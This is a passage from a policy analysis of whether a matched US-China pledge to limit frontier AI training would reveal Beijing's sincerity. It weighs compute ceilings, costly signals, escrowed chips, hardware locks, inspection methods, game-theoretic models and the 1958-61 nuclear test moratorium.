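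A compute ceiling also wouldn't stop companies from improving their algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress in AI to algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs barely grow. Chinese companies have a strong reason to look for more efficient methods because they are short of chips. They could keep doing so under the ceiling, and a ceiling that was strict when signed would restrict them less each time they succeeded. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators set their threshold at 10^25.

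### A freeze that stops the leader first

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Suppose the US and Chinese governments turned this into a matched twelve-month freeze, during which nobody could train a model better than today's best American one.

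American companies would have to stop on the first day, but Chinese companies could carry on until they caught up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it growing from between three and six months to nine, after Washington and American AI companies moved in November against smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres abroad, and the use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, all of which had helped Chinese companies keep up.

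If Chinese companies were nine months behind, they could keep improving their models for nine months and would have to stop for only three. If they were six months behind, they would have to stop for six. Either way, the American lead would be gone by the end of the year. If the November measures slowed the Chinese companies enough, they might not reach the limit at all, and Beijing would keep its promise without doing anything.

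The trailing side gains from a slowdown whether or not it means to keep its word, so a Chinese acceptance wouldn't by itself suggest a trick. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments racing to build superintelligence are in a trust dilemma. Each would rather that both held back, and it races only because it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back. They think the trust dilemma describes superintelligence because even the winner of a race would risk war, loss of control of the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

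The argument assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. A trailing government like this would be eager for the leader to slow down, because it would be more likely to lose the race. It would also be willing to stop when its own companies reached the limit. A government confident of controlling its own AI would have less reason to stop. But both would accept the freeze, probably with equal enthusiasm.

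Beijing's enthusiasm therefore isn't evidence of either sincerity or a trick. A sincere government and an insincere one would only start to act differently around the tenth month, when Chinese companies had caught up and the limit began to hold them back. Until then, American officials would see China keep a promise that required almost no sacrifice.

The theory that a matching pledge would be a trick also doesn't easily explain Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for a slowdown. If a pause would only benefit China, its Foreign Ministry might have welcomed the American debate in September instead of dismissing it as fear-mongering. Perhaps Chinese officials thought that American companies would cheat, or that the terms would keep China in second place. An insincere government might also hold back at first to get better terms. Still, Beijing's response suggests that it doesn't see American offers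 to slow down as a benefit without drawbacks.

### A limit that ends soon

Suppose the two governments agree to halt large training runs for 90 days, with an option to renew. Chinese companies could spend the time collecting data, testing ideas on small models and installing chips, and then start the runs they had planned. The halt would delay those runs by at most three months. An insincere government could then let the pledge expire without breaking its word.

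In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein offers an explanation of why a stronger power might accept such a deal. On the usual theory, a declining power should fight before a rising one overtakes it, since the rising power may abandon any bargain once it is stronger. According to the Modern War Institute's review, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, Edelstein finds that rising and declining powers cooperate far more often than the theory predicts. He attributes this to leaders' time horizons, or how heavily they discount the future. A leader who cares mostly about the next few years will take the benefits of cooperation now and worry less about a rival's strength in twenty years.

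Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* explains that an established power often looks for quick gains, while a rising one can hide its strength and bide its time, as China did under Deng Xiaoping. A rising power therefore has a reason to keep its rivals thinking about the short term. On the blog Page 99 Test (2017), Edelstein gives the example of Gustav Stresemann, Germany's foreign minister in the 1920s, who reassured other European leaders that Germany's intentions were benign. Edelstein thinks Stresemann's sincerity matters less than the fact that the other powers felt comfortable enough to relax the pressure of the Treaty of Versailles.

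A run of 90-day AI pledges could work in a similar way. American officials would have a success to report every quarter and might pay less attention to what Chinese companies could do in three years. Edelstein's examples also show why an observer can't infer deceit from patience. Germany might have stayed peaceful under different leaders, and its reassurances in the 1920s would have looked the same.

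AI could make waiting even more attractive because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, in which today's penalties lose their force as a government grows stronger. Economic sanctions would matter less to a country that its AI had made far richer, and a damaged reputation would matter less to one that no longer needed others' cooperation.

Patell and Guest model one state trying to reassure another. The first state, which is either restrained or aggressive, sends a signal, and the second state then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the first state gets a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. If only a restrained state would send a certain signal, the second state would believe it and hold off. But then an aggressive state would do better to send the same signal, avoid the war, and decide later whether breaking its promise was worth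 the penalty. So the signal can't separate the two types.

A penalty at least as large as the prize would still stop the aggressive state from using its advantage, but both types would then make the promise and keep it, so the promise wouldn't distinguish them. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive state is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused while others catch up that it would rather fight at once than make a promise of restraint it would have to keep. It seems rather strange to rely on that kind of government for a test.

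The model covers American promises and leaves open how it would apply to other countries. If Beijing were making the promise, Washington's alternative would more likely be to keep racing than to start a war. But an insincere Beijing would have the same reason to copy a sincere one, as long as it wanted American companies to stop and expected a much larger prize later.

That expectation may be wrong. Waiting helps a government whose position is strengthening, as China's economic position was after the Cold War. Its position in AI chips may not strengthen in the same way. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, because export controls restrict what it most needs to grow. If Chinese leaders share that view, they may doubt that a moment to break out would ever come. They would still want American companies to stop, so they would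 have a reason to match.

### Vague terms

Governments can also make a pledge easy to keep by leaving its main terms undefined. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power for research that makes models more capable, down from 64 per cent in its example. It estimates that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year.

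A cap on shares has an advantage over a fixed ceiling because it would hold back a company with few chips as well as one with many. But it depends on everyone agreeing what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies couldn't evade by relabelling their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They point out that the simplest definition that would work is to count everything an AI company does.

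If Washington and Beijing announced the cap without defining it, a Chinese company could call a project safety research or product development and continue it. If Washington objected, Beijing could say it had understood the cap differently, and American officials would struggle to prove otherwise. An insincere government would therefore risk less by cheating, since the United States might continue its own restraint even if it discovered a breach.

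More technical limits, such as a limit on pretraining loss, can have gaps too. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which companies teach models to write code and solve science problems. A company could stay within the limit and put its spare chips into that stage.

Governments have exploited vague terms before. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s restricted Japan's right to fortify its Pacific islands but didn't define "naval base" or "fortification". Downs and colleagues accept that this ambiguity was a real problem, but not that it excused breaches of the limits on ships, which were clear. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, came closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000.

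Vagueness is weak evidence of bad faith, however, because sincere governments sign vague texts too. Such texts are quicker to negotiate, and officials are often careless with words. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports how Bessent described the accord on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November. He said in a single sentence that humans should be involved in "any" military decision and that AI should not act alone in "major" ones, which are quite different promises. If a Chinese official had said the same thing, some Americans would probably have taken it for a deliberate loophole.

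### A reward on top of American restraint

Washington might also offer Beijing something extra for matching, most obviously access to chips. The best AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. In mid-November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. An earlier estimate in ServerNews had China's access to foreign cloud services growing from the equivalent of a million H100s this year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If Beijing could regain that access by accepting a limit on training, it might do so for the chips alone.

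Chips would be a particularly bad reward for judging sincerity. A tariff cut is worth roughly the same to a sincere government and an insincere one, but chips are worth more to a government that plans to break the limit, because it can use them when it does. In the worked example, suppose that chips were worth 2 to either government and another 2 to one planning a breakout. The pledge would then have to cost between 18 and 20 to separate the two, instead of between 14 and 18. Washington would have to demand more from Beijing, and the range of demands that worked would be narrower.

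How much Beijing would want the chips depends on which ones Washington offered. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 as it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. An offer of more H200s might therefore not tempt Beijing. Better chips or renewed access to foreign data centres probably would, and accepting an offer that included them would be very weak evidence of whether Beijing wanted a limit on AI.

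### What even a modest pledge could cost at home

There is a good argument that any real limit would hurt Beijing, because China has built a great deal on the expectation that its AI industry will grow. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of China's electricity supply that could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Satellite images show that builders demolished villages at Horinger to make room for data centres. Officials who had backed these projects would have to explain why China was now holding its AI companies back.

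Chinese AI companies would have reason to object to a limit on training, since they are already losing access to American chips and to the output of American models. Huawei would presumably sell fewer chips if its customers had to cancel large training runs, just when the government wants it to replace Nvidia. The government can order companies to comply, but it would still need to write rules, check that companies followed them and deal with those that lost business.

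The worked example assumed that a government cheating in secret would avoid the whole cost of the limit. In practice, it would have to make its best-known companies obey, because otherwise anyone could see that it was cheating. It would then face those companies' complaints even while a secret programme carried on elsewhere, so the pledge might cost an insincere government quite a lot.

These costs may still be modest for the pledges that are easiest to agree on. Power stations and data centres remain useful if companies train fewer large models. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company that cuts capabilities research from 64 per cent of its computing power to 19 per cent raises the share it uses to serve customers from 19 per cent to 51 per cent. Chinese companies that are short of chips might welcome the chance to serve more customers, provided their American competitors also had to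 stop improving. Growth from better models would slow only later, possibly after a short pledge had ended.

A sincere government would face these costs too, but signs of them would help American officials judge how deep the pledge was. A large Chinese AI company cancelling an announced training run, or complaining about the new rules, would be better evidence of depth than anything in the Foreign Ministry's statement. Silence would be harder to interpret, because a Chinese company might have good reasons to keep its complaints private.

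## Which features of a pledge would make pretending expensive?

An insincere government gives up very little by matching a pledge with a high ceiling, a short term or a vague definition. American negotiators could ask for terms that require larger sacrifices, but some of those terms would hurt a sincere Beijing as much as an insincere one, and a government that cheats in secret could dodge others. A lot depends on when Beijing has to make its sacrifices and whether it can later recover what it gave up.

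### Four kinds of cost

Quek sorts costly signals by whether a government bears the cost when it sends the signal or later, and by whether the amount depends on the government then keeping its word. These two distinctions give the four kinds of cost introduced earlier, and the table has an example of each that Beijing could offer.

| | The cost is the same whatever Beijing does next | The cost depends on whether Beijing keeps the limit |
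|---|---|---|
| **Beijing pays now** | Sunk cost: it scraps a stock of advanced AI chips before the limit starts. | Reducible cost: it leaves a large deposit with a third country, which returns it if the limit holds. |
| **Beijing pays later** | Instalment cost: it pays for foreign inspectors, and puts up with them, every month. | Tied hands: it agrees in advance to penalties for breaking the limit. |

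Real signals usually combine these kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. If Beijing scrapped chips on television, it would both sink a cost and tie its hands, because a later breach would look worse.

Reducible costs are paid up front and offset later if the government does what it said it would do. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation was a nuisance, but it would have left fewer Americans in danger if war came, so it made the threat of war easier to believe. A government can make a promise more believable in the same way, by spending money now to make the promise cheaper to keep. Beijing could, for example, refit its largest training clusters to run models for customers, and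 would earn the money back only if it stayed out of large training runs.

One weakness of instalment costs is that a government may stop incurring them. Beijing could welcome inspectors in January and expel them in April. Quek concludes that these instalments may need some support from tied hands, such as a penalty for expelling the inspectors.

Quek also tested how believable each kind of cost makes a threat. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and had accepted a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. All four kinds of cost made the threat more believable at 10, but at 2 only reducible costs did. This suggests that small costs of the other three kinds wouldn't persuade many people. However, participants judged a threat between invented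 countries, so the result may not hold for American officials judging a Chinese promise. The experiment also didn't test whether participants' beliefs were correct.

### What each kind of cost reveals

Patell and Guest ask whether they would be right. In the games described earlier, an American government about to gain a decisive advantage from AI tries to persuade its rival not to start a preventive war.

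Sunk costs are a poor test of sincerity here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would lose 3 from the war, and that using the advantage would be worth 10 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 3 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 13, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to use its advantage. So the aggressive government would match any payment the restrained one was willing to make. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the government pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

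Penalties and deposits work differently, because a government suffers the loss only if it breaks its word. A penalty of 10 or more would make even the aggressive government keep the promise, but the rival still couldn't tell which type of government it faced.

Patell and Guest assume that a restrained government gains nothing from its promise except avoiding war, so an aggressive government always has more to gain from being believed. But a sincere Beijing that matches an AI pledge also gains because American companies stop too, which lowers the shared risk.

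In the earlier worked example, with a shallow pledge and weak monitoring, a sincere government got 13 from matching, and an insincere one got 10.4 by matching and cheating in secret. Suppose Beijing must also pay a sunk cost of 12, openly, before American restraint begins. A sincere government would still come out ahead by 1, but an insincere one would lose 1.6, so it would refuse. It could still avoid the cost of the limit by cheating in secret, but it couldn't avoid the sunk cost that way because the payment is public.

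In the example, American restraint is worth only 10 to Beijing, so it's hard to imagine Chinese leaders agreeing to a payment of 12. Also, if breaking the limit at the right moment were worth 9 instead of 4, an insincere government could match, wait, and gain 14 before subtracting the payment. It would then be willing to pay more than a sincere one, as Patell and Guest found. Their pessimism about sunk costs therefore applies if Beijing expects to gain a great deal from breaking out, but probably not if it doubts it could ever catch up.

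Penalties would help American officials in a way that Patell and Guest's model doesn't make clear. Suppose inspections rule out secret cheating, and leaving the limit early would cost Beijing at least 4, the value of a breakout. An insincere government would then have no reason to leave, so it would match only if the limit cost it less than the 10 it gets from American restraint. Without the penalty, it would match at any cost below 14. A sincere government never expects to face the penalty, so it still accepts any cost up to 18. The penalty therefore widens the range of limits that would separate the two governments from 14–18 to 10–18. A penalty alone doesn't show whether Beijing is sincere, but it makes it much easier to choose a limit that does.

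### Deposits and locks

The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation, which may matter little to a government that is about to become far more powerful. Patell and Guest look to escrow for a stronger deterrent, in which a third party holds valuable property and returns it only if the government keeps its word.

If the third party returns the deposited property after two years, an insincere government can wait until then. It's also hard to choose the amount, because a sum that looks huge today could be trivial to a country that AI has made rich. One speculative suggestion is to deposit historical treasures, which AI wouldn't make more abundant. A strong enough country might also take its property back by force.

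AI chips avoid the problem of the return date because a government could keep them in a third country permanently and use them over the internet. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Patell and Guest had American chips in mind, but the idea might suit China better, since Chinese companies already rent a lot of computing power abroad. Keeping chips in a third country would also improve the offer of chips as a reward, because a government planning a breakout would value them much less if the host could switch them off.

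A government could go further than putting down a deposit by making it difficult or impossible to break its own promise. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Their examples are AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or refuse to use them. They see serious difficulties with this approach, since nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, a rival would struggle to confirm that no other systems existed, and a system with the guarantee might help build a successor without it.

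A limit on training is easier to build into hardware than a limit on what AI systems do. Scher and Thiergart describe grouping chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text of a model's answers but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when training a big model together. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

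Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a more ambitious lock, a security processor sealed in with each AI chip that allows only permitted work. Because each country would suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design, they suggest fitting two security processors, one from each side, which must agree before the chip does anything. They also want an international body to test one in every thousand finished devices. Someone who slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production would then face a 63 per cent chance that the testers picked at least one, assuming they pick at random and recognise tampering. Such a lock would bind even a government that had changed its mind since signing. But if one country secretly found a way around it, the other would still be bound, and the cheat's advantage would be larger than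 under ordinary inspections.

### Early costs and automatic consequences

A ceiling restricts Beijing only if a Chinese company was about to cross it. Before the governments set the ceiling, each could give the other a list of the training runs its companies have scheduled for the year. An insincere government would be tempted to pad its list with runs nobody meant to do and cancel them later, so American officials would have to compare China's list with the chips and electricity each company had set aside.

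The timing of the burdens matters as well as their total. Suppose a limit imposes a total burden of 15 on Beijing over two years. Inspectors are good enough to rule out hiding, and American restraint is worth 5 a year to Beijing. If the burden is 5 in the first year and 10 in the second, an insincere government can match, leave after a year, and gain 4. If the burden is 10 in the first year and 5 in the second, it would lose 1 whether it left after a year or stayed to the end and then broke out. A sincere government gains 3 under either schedule.

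This is a problem because two suspicious governments would naturally begin with rising steps. Washington could keep them if its own restraint also rose, one step behind. Suppose the burden on Beijing is 7 in the first year and 8 in the second, and American restraint is worth 2 and then 8. An insincere government again loses 1 by leaving early. But a sincere Beijing would have to give up a lot in the first year and trust Washington to deliver in the second, and it might reasonably refuse.

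Terms can also slow a breach. Scher and colleagues propose that owners move small groups of chips into larger monitored data centres and use them remotely. Once the chips were there, a government would need to move or seize them before it could misuse them in secret, which would give inspectors time to notice.

An insincere government might also be reluctant to enforce its pledge against Chinese companies. Publicly fining a leading developer or refusing a licence would upset people whom Beijing needs for its technology plans, but fining an unknown start-up would show very little. Governments tend to be lenient with their own leading companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes international search warrants, each approved by a judge whom the host country has agreed to, partly to avoid lax self-policing.

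These features deter no one unless the other side reacts to a breach. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious failure to comply to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI pledge could work the same way, with the limits on American companies lapsing a set number of days after a finding of breach. An American president would then not have to choose between ignoring a violation and admitting that the agreement had failed.

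An automatic lapse makes mistakes more harmful, though, because a false alarm could end a pledge that both sides were keeping. Letting someone stop the lapse would reduce that danger, but an insincere government would then focus on persuading that person. Beijing would also want to know who makes the finding that triggers the lapse, since it would hardly accept one from American intelligence agencies alone.

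### What inspectors could see

A lower ceiling requires better monitoring. A month-long run of 10^26 operations takes about 100,000 H100s, one of 10^25 takes 10,000, and one of 10^24 takes 1,000. Beijing gives up more under a lower ceiling, so accepting one is stronger evidence of sincerity, but American officials then have to find much smaller hidden sites.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for a ceiling of 10^25, but not for the 10^24 they propose, unless other evidence filled the gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers sites of 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents and how much help monitors would need from the host country, such as access to its airspace or cooperation from its electricity companies. Its estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody were, monitors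 couldn't fully rule out even a site of 100,000, according to the paper, though concealing one would be difficult.

Counting chips also gives a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could have hidden. According to the same paper, researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them, and could probably trace much of the remainder. That leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which is a very loose bound because a tenth of that number would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a month if the chips were H100s.

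Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so monitors can watch the supply chain, whereas a cheater can spread one training run across many modest sites that don't look suspicious from above. Inspectors would either count the chips and install cameras, or the chips would report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the second method needs better chip security than exists now.

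Inspectors could learn much more at declared sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use today and as the method with the strongest precedent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long inspected nuclear sites. But inspections take a lot of labour, and a team that visits twice a year can't see what happens between visits. Cameras help fill that gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also borrows the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, to prevent anyone from building a data centre with a hidden room of undeclared chips.

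Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could re-run a sample to see whether the results matched. Re-running the jobs would need a data centre that both countries trusted with their companies' secrets, and none exists yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to record evidence of how a cluster uses its computing power, but doesn't cover undeclared computing power. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell training from other work by watching electricity use, at least if a government was trying to fool them.

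Chinese companies' use of foreign cloud services would need its own checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to each customer, and inspecting data centres by video. The paper is about American export controls, but it presents them as a chance to test methods that a later agreement could use.

People may be the best source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and to reveal things that cameras can't, such as what a research team was trying to do. But an engineer in China who reported a secret state project to foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends anonymous channels, and suggests that monitors read the public scientific literature, as the IAEA does.

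### What they would miss

The same paper finds AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons work. Only the chips and data centres have much of a physical footprint, and research needs relatively few of them. A Chinese team could therefore develop more efficient training methods on a cluster too small for anyone to notice, and those methods would let it train more capable models under any fixed limit on computing power.

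A limit on the size of each training run doesn't restrict small runs, and a company can learn from many small experiments what it would otherwise have learned from a few big ones. Distributed training makes this problem worse, since a cheater could divide a forbidden run among several sites, none of which would look suspicious on its own.

Using existing models for AI research may be the hardest thing to catch. From outside, a model writing code for a new training method looks like one writing code for a bank. Scher and Thiergart's slow connections wouldn't help, because they are meant to let a data centre run models freely while stopping it from training large ones. Monitoring how models are used would mean knowing about every copy and looking at its work, which few governments or companies would allow.

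The published estimates cover a site that nobody is hiding, the number of missing chips, or a batch of tampered devices. Together, they don't give the probability that inspectors would find a hidden Chinese programme within a year. In the worked example, an insincere government does better by cheating secretly than by refusing the pledge until the chance of discovery passes one half. A chance that high seems achievable for a secret site with 100,000 chips, but probably not for a few hundred researchers with 1,000 chips.

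### How long monitoring keeps working

Gan works out how much monitoring an agreement needs and how long governments would be willing to pay for it. In the model described earlier, a country that cheats ends up 0.7 better off than one that keeps the pause, unless its rival discovers the cheating in time and restarts, which leaves the cheater 1.5 worse off. Cheating therefore brings no gain on average once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7 divided by 2.2 (the sum of the two amounts), or about 32 per cent.

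At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need twelve months to catch up in secret. Inspectors have that long to find this work, so they need to average at least one discovery every 31 months. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. With Gan's costs, that would pay for at most one discovery every 18 months on average.

Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so the country that is behind needs less and less time to catch up. After one year, inspectors have 8.6 months to find a secret programme, and after two years they have 5.7. They have to work faster as the pause goes on, and in month 19 the monitoring this requires becomes more expensive than cooperation is worth. Both governments would then prefer to race.

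That date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until about month 32. It ends before month 11 if the victim takes two months to restart after a discovery, or if computing power doubles every three months. If both countries also promise to do equal amounts of safety research, and can check this, it lasts beyond month 25. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost. China is currently far from that position.

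Gan treats the growth of computing power as given. But if growth in chips weakens the agreement over time, limiting new chips should slow that process, and a promise by Beijing to stop expanding its largest clusters would be more valuable than it looks. It would also be a better test of sincerity, because stopping would be painful for a government that has built so many power stations and data centres for AI. Washington would have to stop expanding American clusters as well.

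Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that some have no evidence behind them, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also leaves out false alarms. A 32 per cent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

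### Whether verification can be imperfect

Katzke and Futerman argue that inspectors don't need to catch everything. In their illustration of the trust dilemma, each government gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government then does better by holding back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Inspectors would only have to provide a little confidence at first, which would grow as each side watched the other comply.

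The argument is sound for governments with those preferences, but an insincere government would rather race alone than see both sides stop. American officials are trying to find out whether Beijing would too. Katzke and Futerman think any rational government that understood the dangers would see that racing alone was a bad idea, but a Chinese leadership that believed it had its own AI companies under control might disagree.

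Gan's result is more useful here because it allows for governments that would like to cheat and still requires only a modest chance of discovery. Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion. They set the value of cooperation at 1, the value of winning an AI race at 1.5, and the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 10 per cent. An agreement is then stable as long as the first country to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning the race that follows. If winning were worth 2, the same formula would give 56 per cent. They treat losing the race as equal to a catastrophe, and they admit that this probably makes cheating look less tempting than it is.

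In Aarne and Petrie's model, the more dangerous a race would be, the more stable the agreement. But when Gan tests much higher risks, with a race ending in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, restarting is so dangerous that the leading country would rather keep waiting, even after discovering a breach. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.

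The hardest government to deter would be one that has little fear of its own AI and thinks Americans are too frightened of theirs to restart. Making the pledge lapse automatically would help deter such a government, if Beijing believed that no president would find a way to stop the lapse.

### A sincere government that won't open its doors

A Chinese government could want the limit, mean to keep it, and still reject the strict terms in this section because it didn't want foreigners inspecting its data centres. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it endangers the country's security.

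Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable for superintelligence, because the largest training projects look different from ordinary AI work and governments could keep military systems out of the same buildings. That would be harder with a low limit, because inspectors would have to visit many more sites. Scher and colleagues note that owners often keep AI chips alongside other computers.

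In the worked example, suppose intrusive inspections would expose secrets worth 4 to either kind of government. Inspections then have the same effect as a deeper limit, and the limits that separate the two governments fall from between 14 and 18 to between 10 and 14. A negotiator who had set a limit in the original range and then added inspections would drive the sincere government away too. If the secrets were worth 8 to the sincere government and still 4 to the insincere one, no limit would separate them.

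Negotiators can make inspections less revealing. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other, allowed the observed country to inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. They consider verification research one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together, much as the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested nuclear monitoring methods. Chips that report only their rough location, or slow connections that inspectors can check without seeing any code, would require a secretive government to disclose less than a register of every computing job would.

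Washington could also let Beijing choose between thorough inspections and lighter ones combined with a visible sacrifice, either scrapping chips or moving a large number of them to a country that could switch them off. A sincere government with a lot to hide might choose the sacrifice. In the example, it would gain 1 by giving up 12 under weak monitoring, while a government that planned to cheat in secret would lose 1.6. If Beijing refused both offers, secrecy alone would be less likely to explain it, though Beijing might simply think the sacrifice was too large. Beijing could also fairly ask whether American companies would let Chinese inspectors in.

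## What happened when rivals matched each other's pledges before?

In each of the five cases below, Moscow or Beijing accepted a limit that Washington had also accepted, or offered one of its own. Some were treaties and others began with one side acting alone, so not all were conditional pledges in the strict sense. But in each case Americans had to guess the other government's intentions, as they would with a matched AI pledge. In several cases, enough information has since come out to compare what American officials believed with what the other side was doing.

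### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

Soviet leaders had called for a ban on nuclear tests since the mid-1950s. Early in 1958 they proposed that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stop testing, and at the end of March they announced that they were stopping on their own. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, this put Washington under great political pressure. The timing also suited Moscow, because Soviet scientists had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one.

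President Dwight Eisenhower halted American nuclear tests on October 31, 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain. The Soviets set off two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped, though neither side had signed an agreement. In August 1959 Moscow promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. That December Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to resume but would give notice first.

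Both sides gave up little at the start of the moratorium, when their scientists had fresh results to study, but they gave up more as the scientists came up with designs they couldn't test. An anniversary essay in Project Syndicate calls the moratorium fragile from the beginning because weapons establishments pushed hard to resume testing.

American agencies could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from its radioactive debris, but a small one underground was much harder to find. In April 1961 they devoted an intelligence estimate to whether the Soviets were testing in secret, and in September they still didn't know. Meanwhile, scientists at Los Alamos were secretly running experiments that each released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower's administration had decided that these didn't count as tests.

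At the end of August 1961, Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on September 1. Within days, President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes him as saying that the Soviets had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". On October 30, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The Soviet series included about 50 tests, according to Time, and a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe found that the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States.

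American intelligence analysts tried to explain why the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. Their September 7 estimate, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), gave growing weight to the technical and military needs that Soviet generals were pressing on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. It also dated Moscow's loss of interest in a permanent test ban to the early spring. According to the CIA's copy of the same estimate (1961), the Berlin crisis had almost certainly played a major role. Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany and said that his government had resumed testing "with an aching heart", according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*.

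Andrei Sakharov, a physicist on the Soviet bomb programme, wrote in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists on July 10 that they would test again that autumn. Sakharov sent him a note arguing that more tests would mostly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. Diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating a permanent ban at the time. But the list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 has none between November 1958 and September 1961, so the Soviets apparently kept to the limit until they openly dropped it.

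An observer who decided in 1960 that Moscow was keeping its word would therefore have been right, but would not have known that it would resume testing. Khrushchev may have planned all along to stop only while it suited him, or he may have meant to keep the moratorium until the Berlin crisis and his generals changed his mind. The record fits both explanations. In response, Kennedy said that any future ban would need inspectors who could detect preparations for a test as well as the test itself.

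### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and limit its research to defence. This was a real sacrifice for the American scientists who made the weapons, but a small one for the country. Nixon's advisers doubted that germs were of much military use, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

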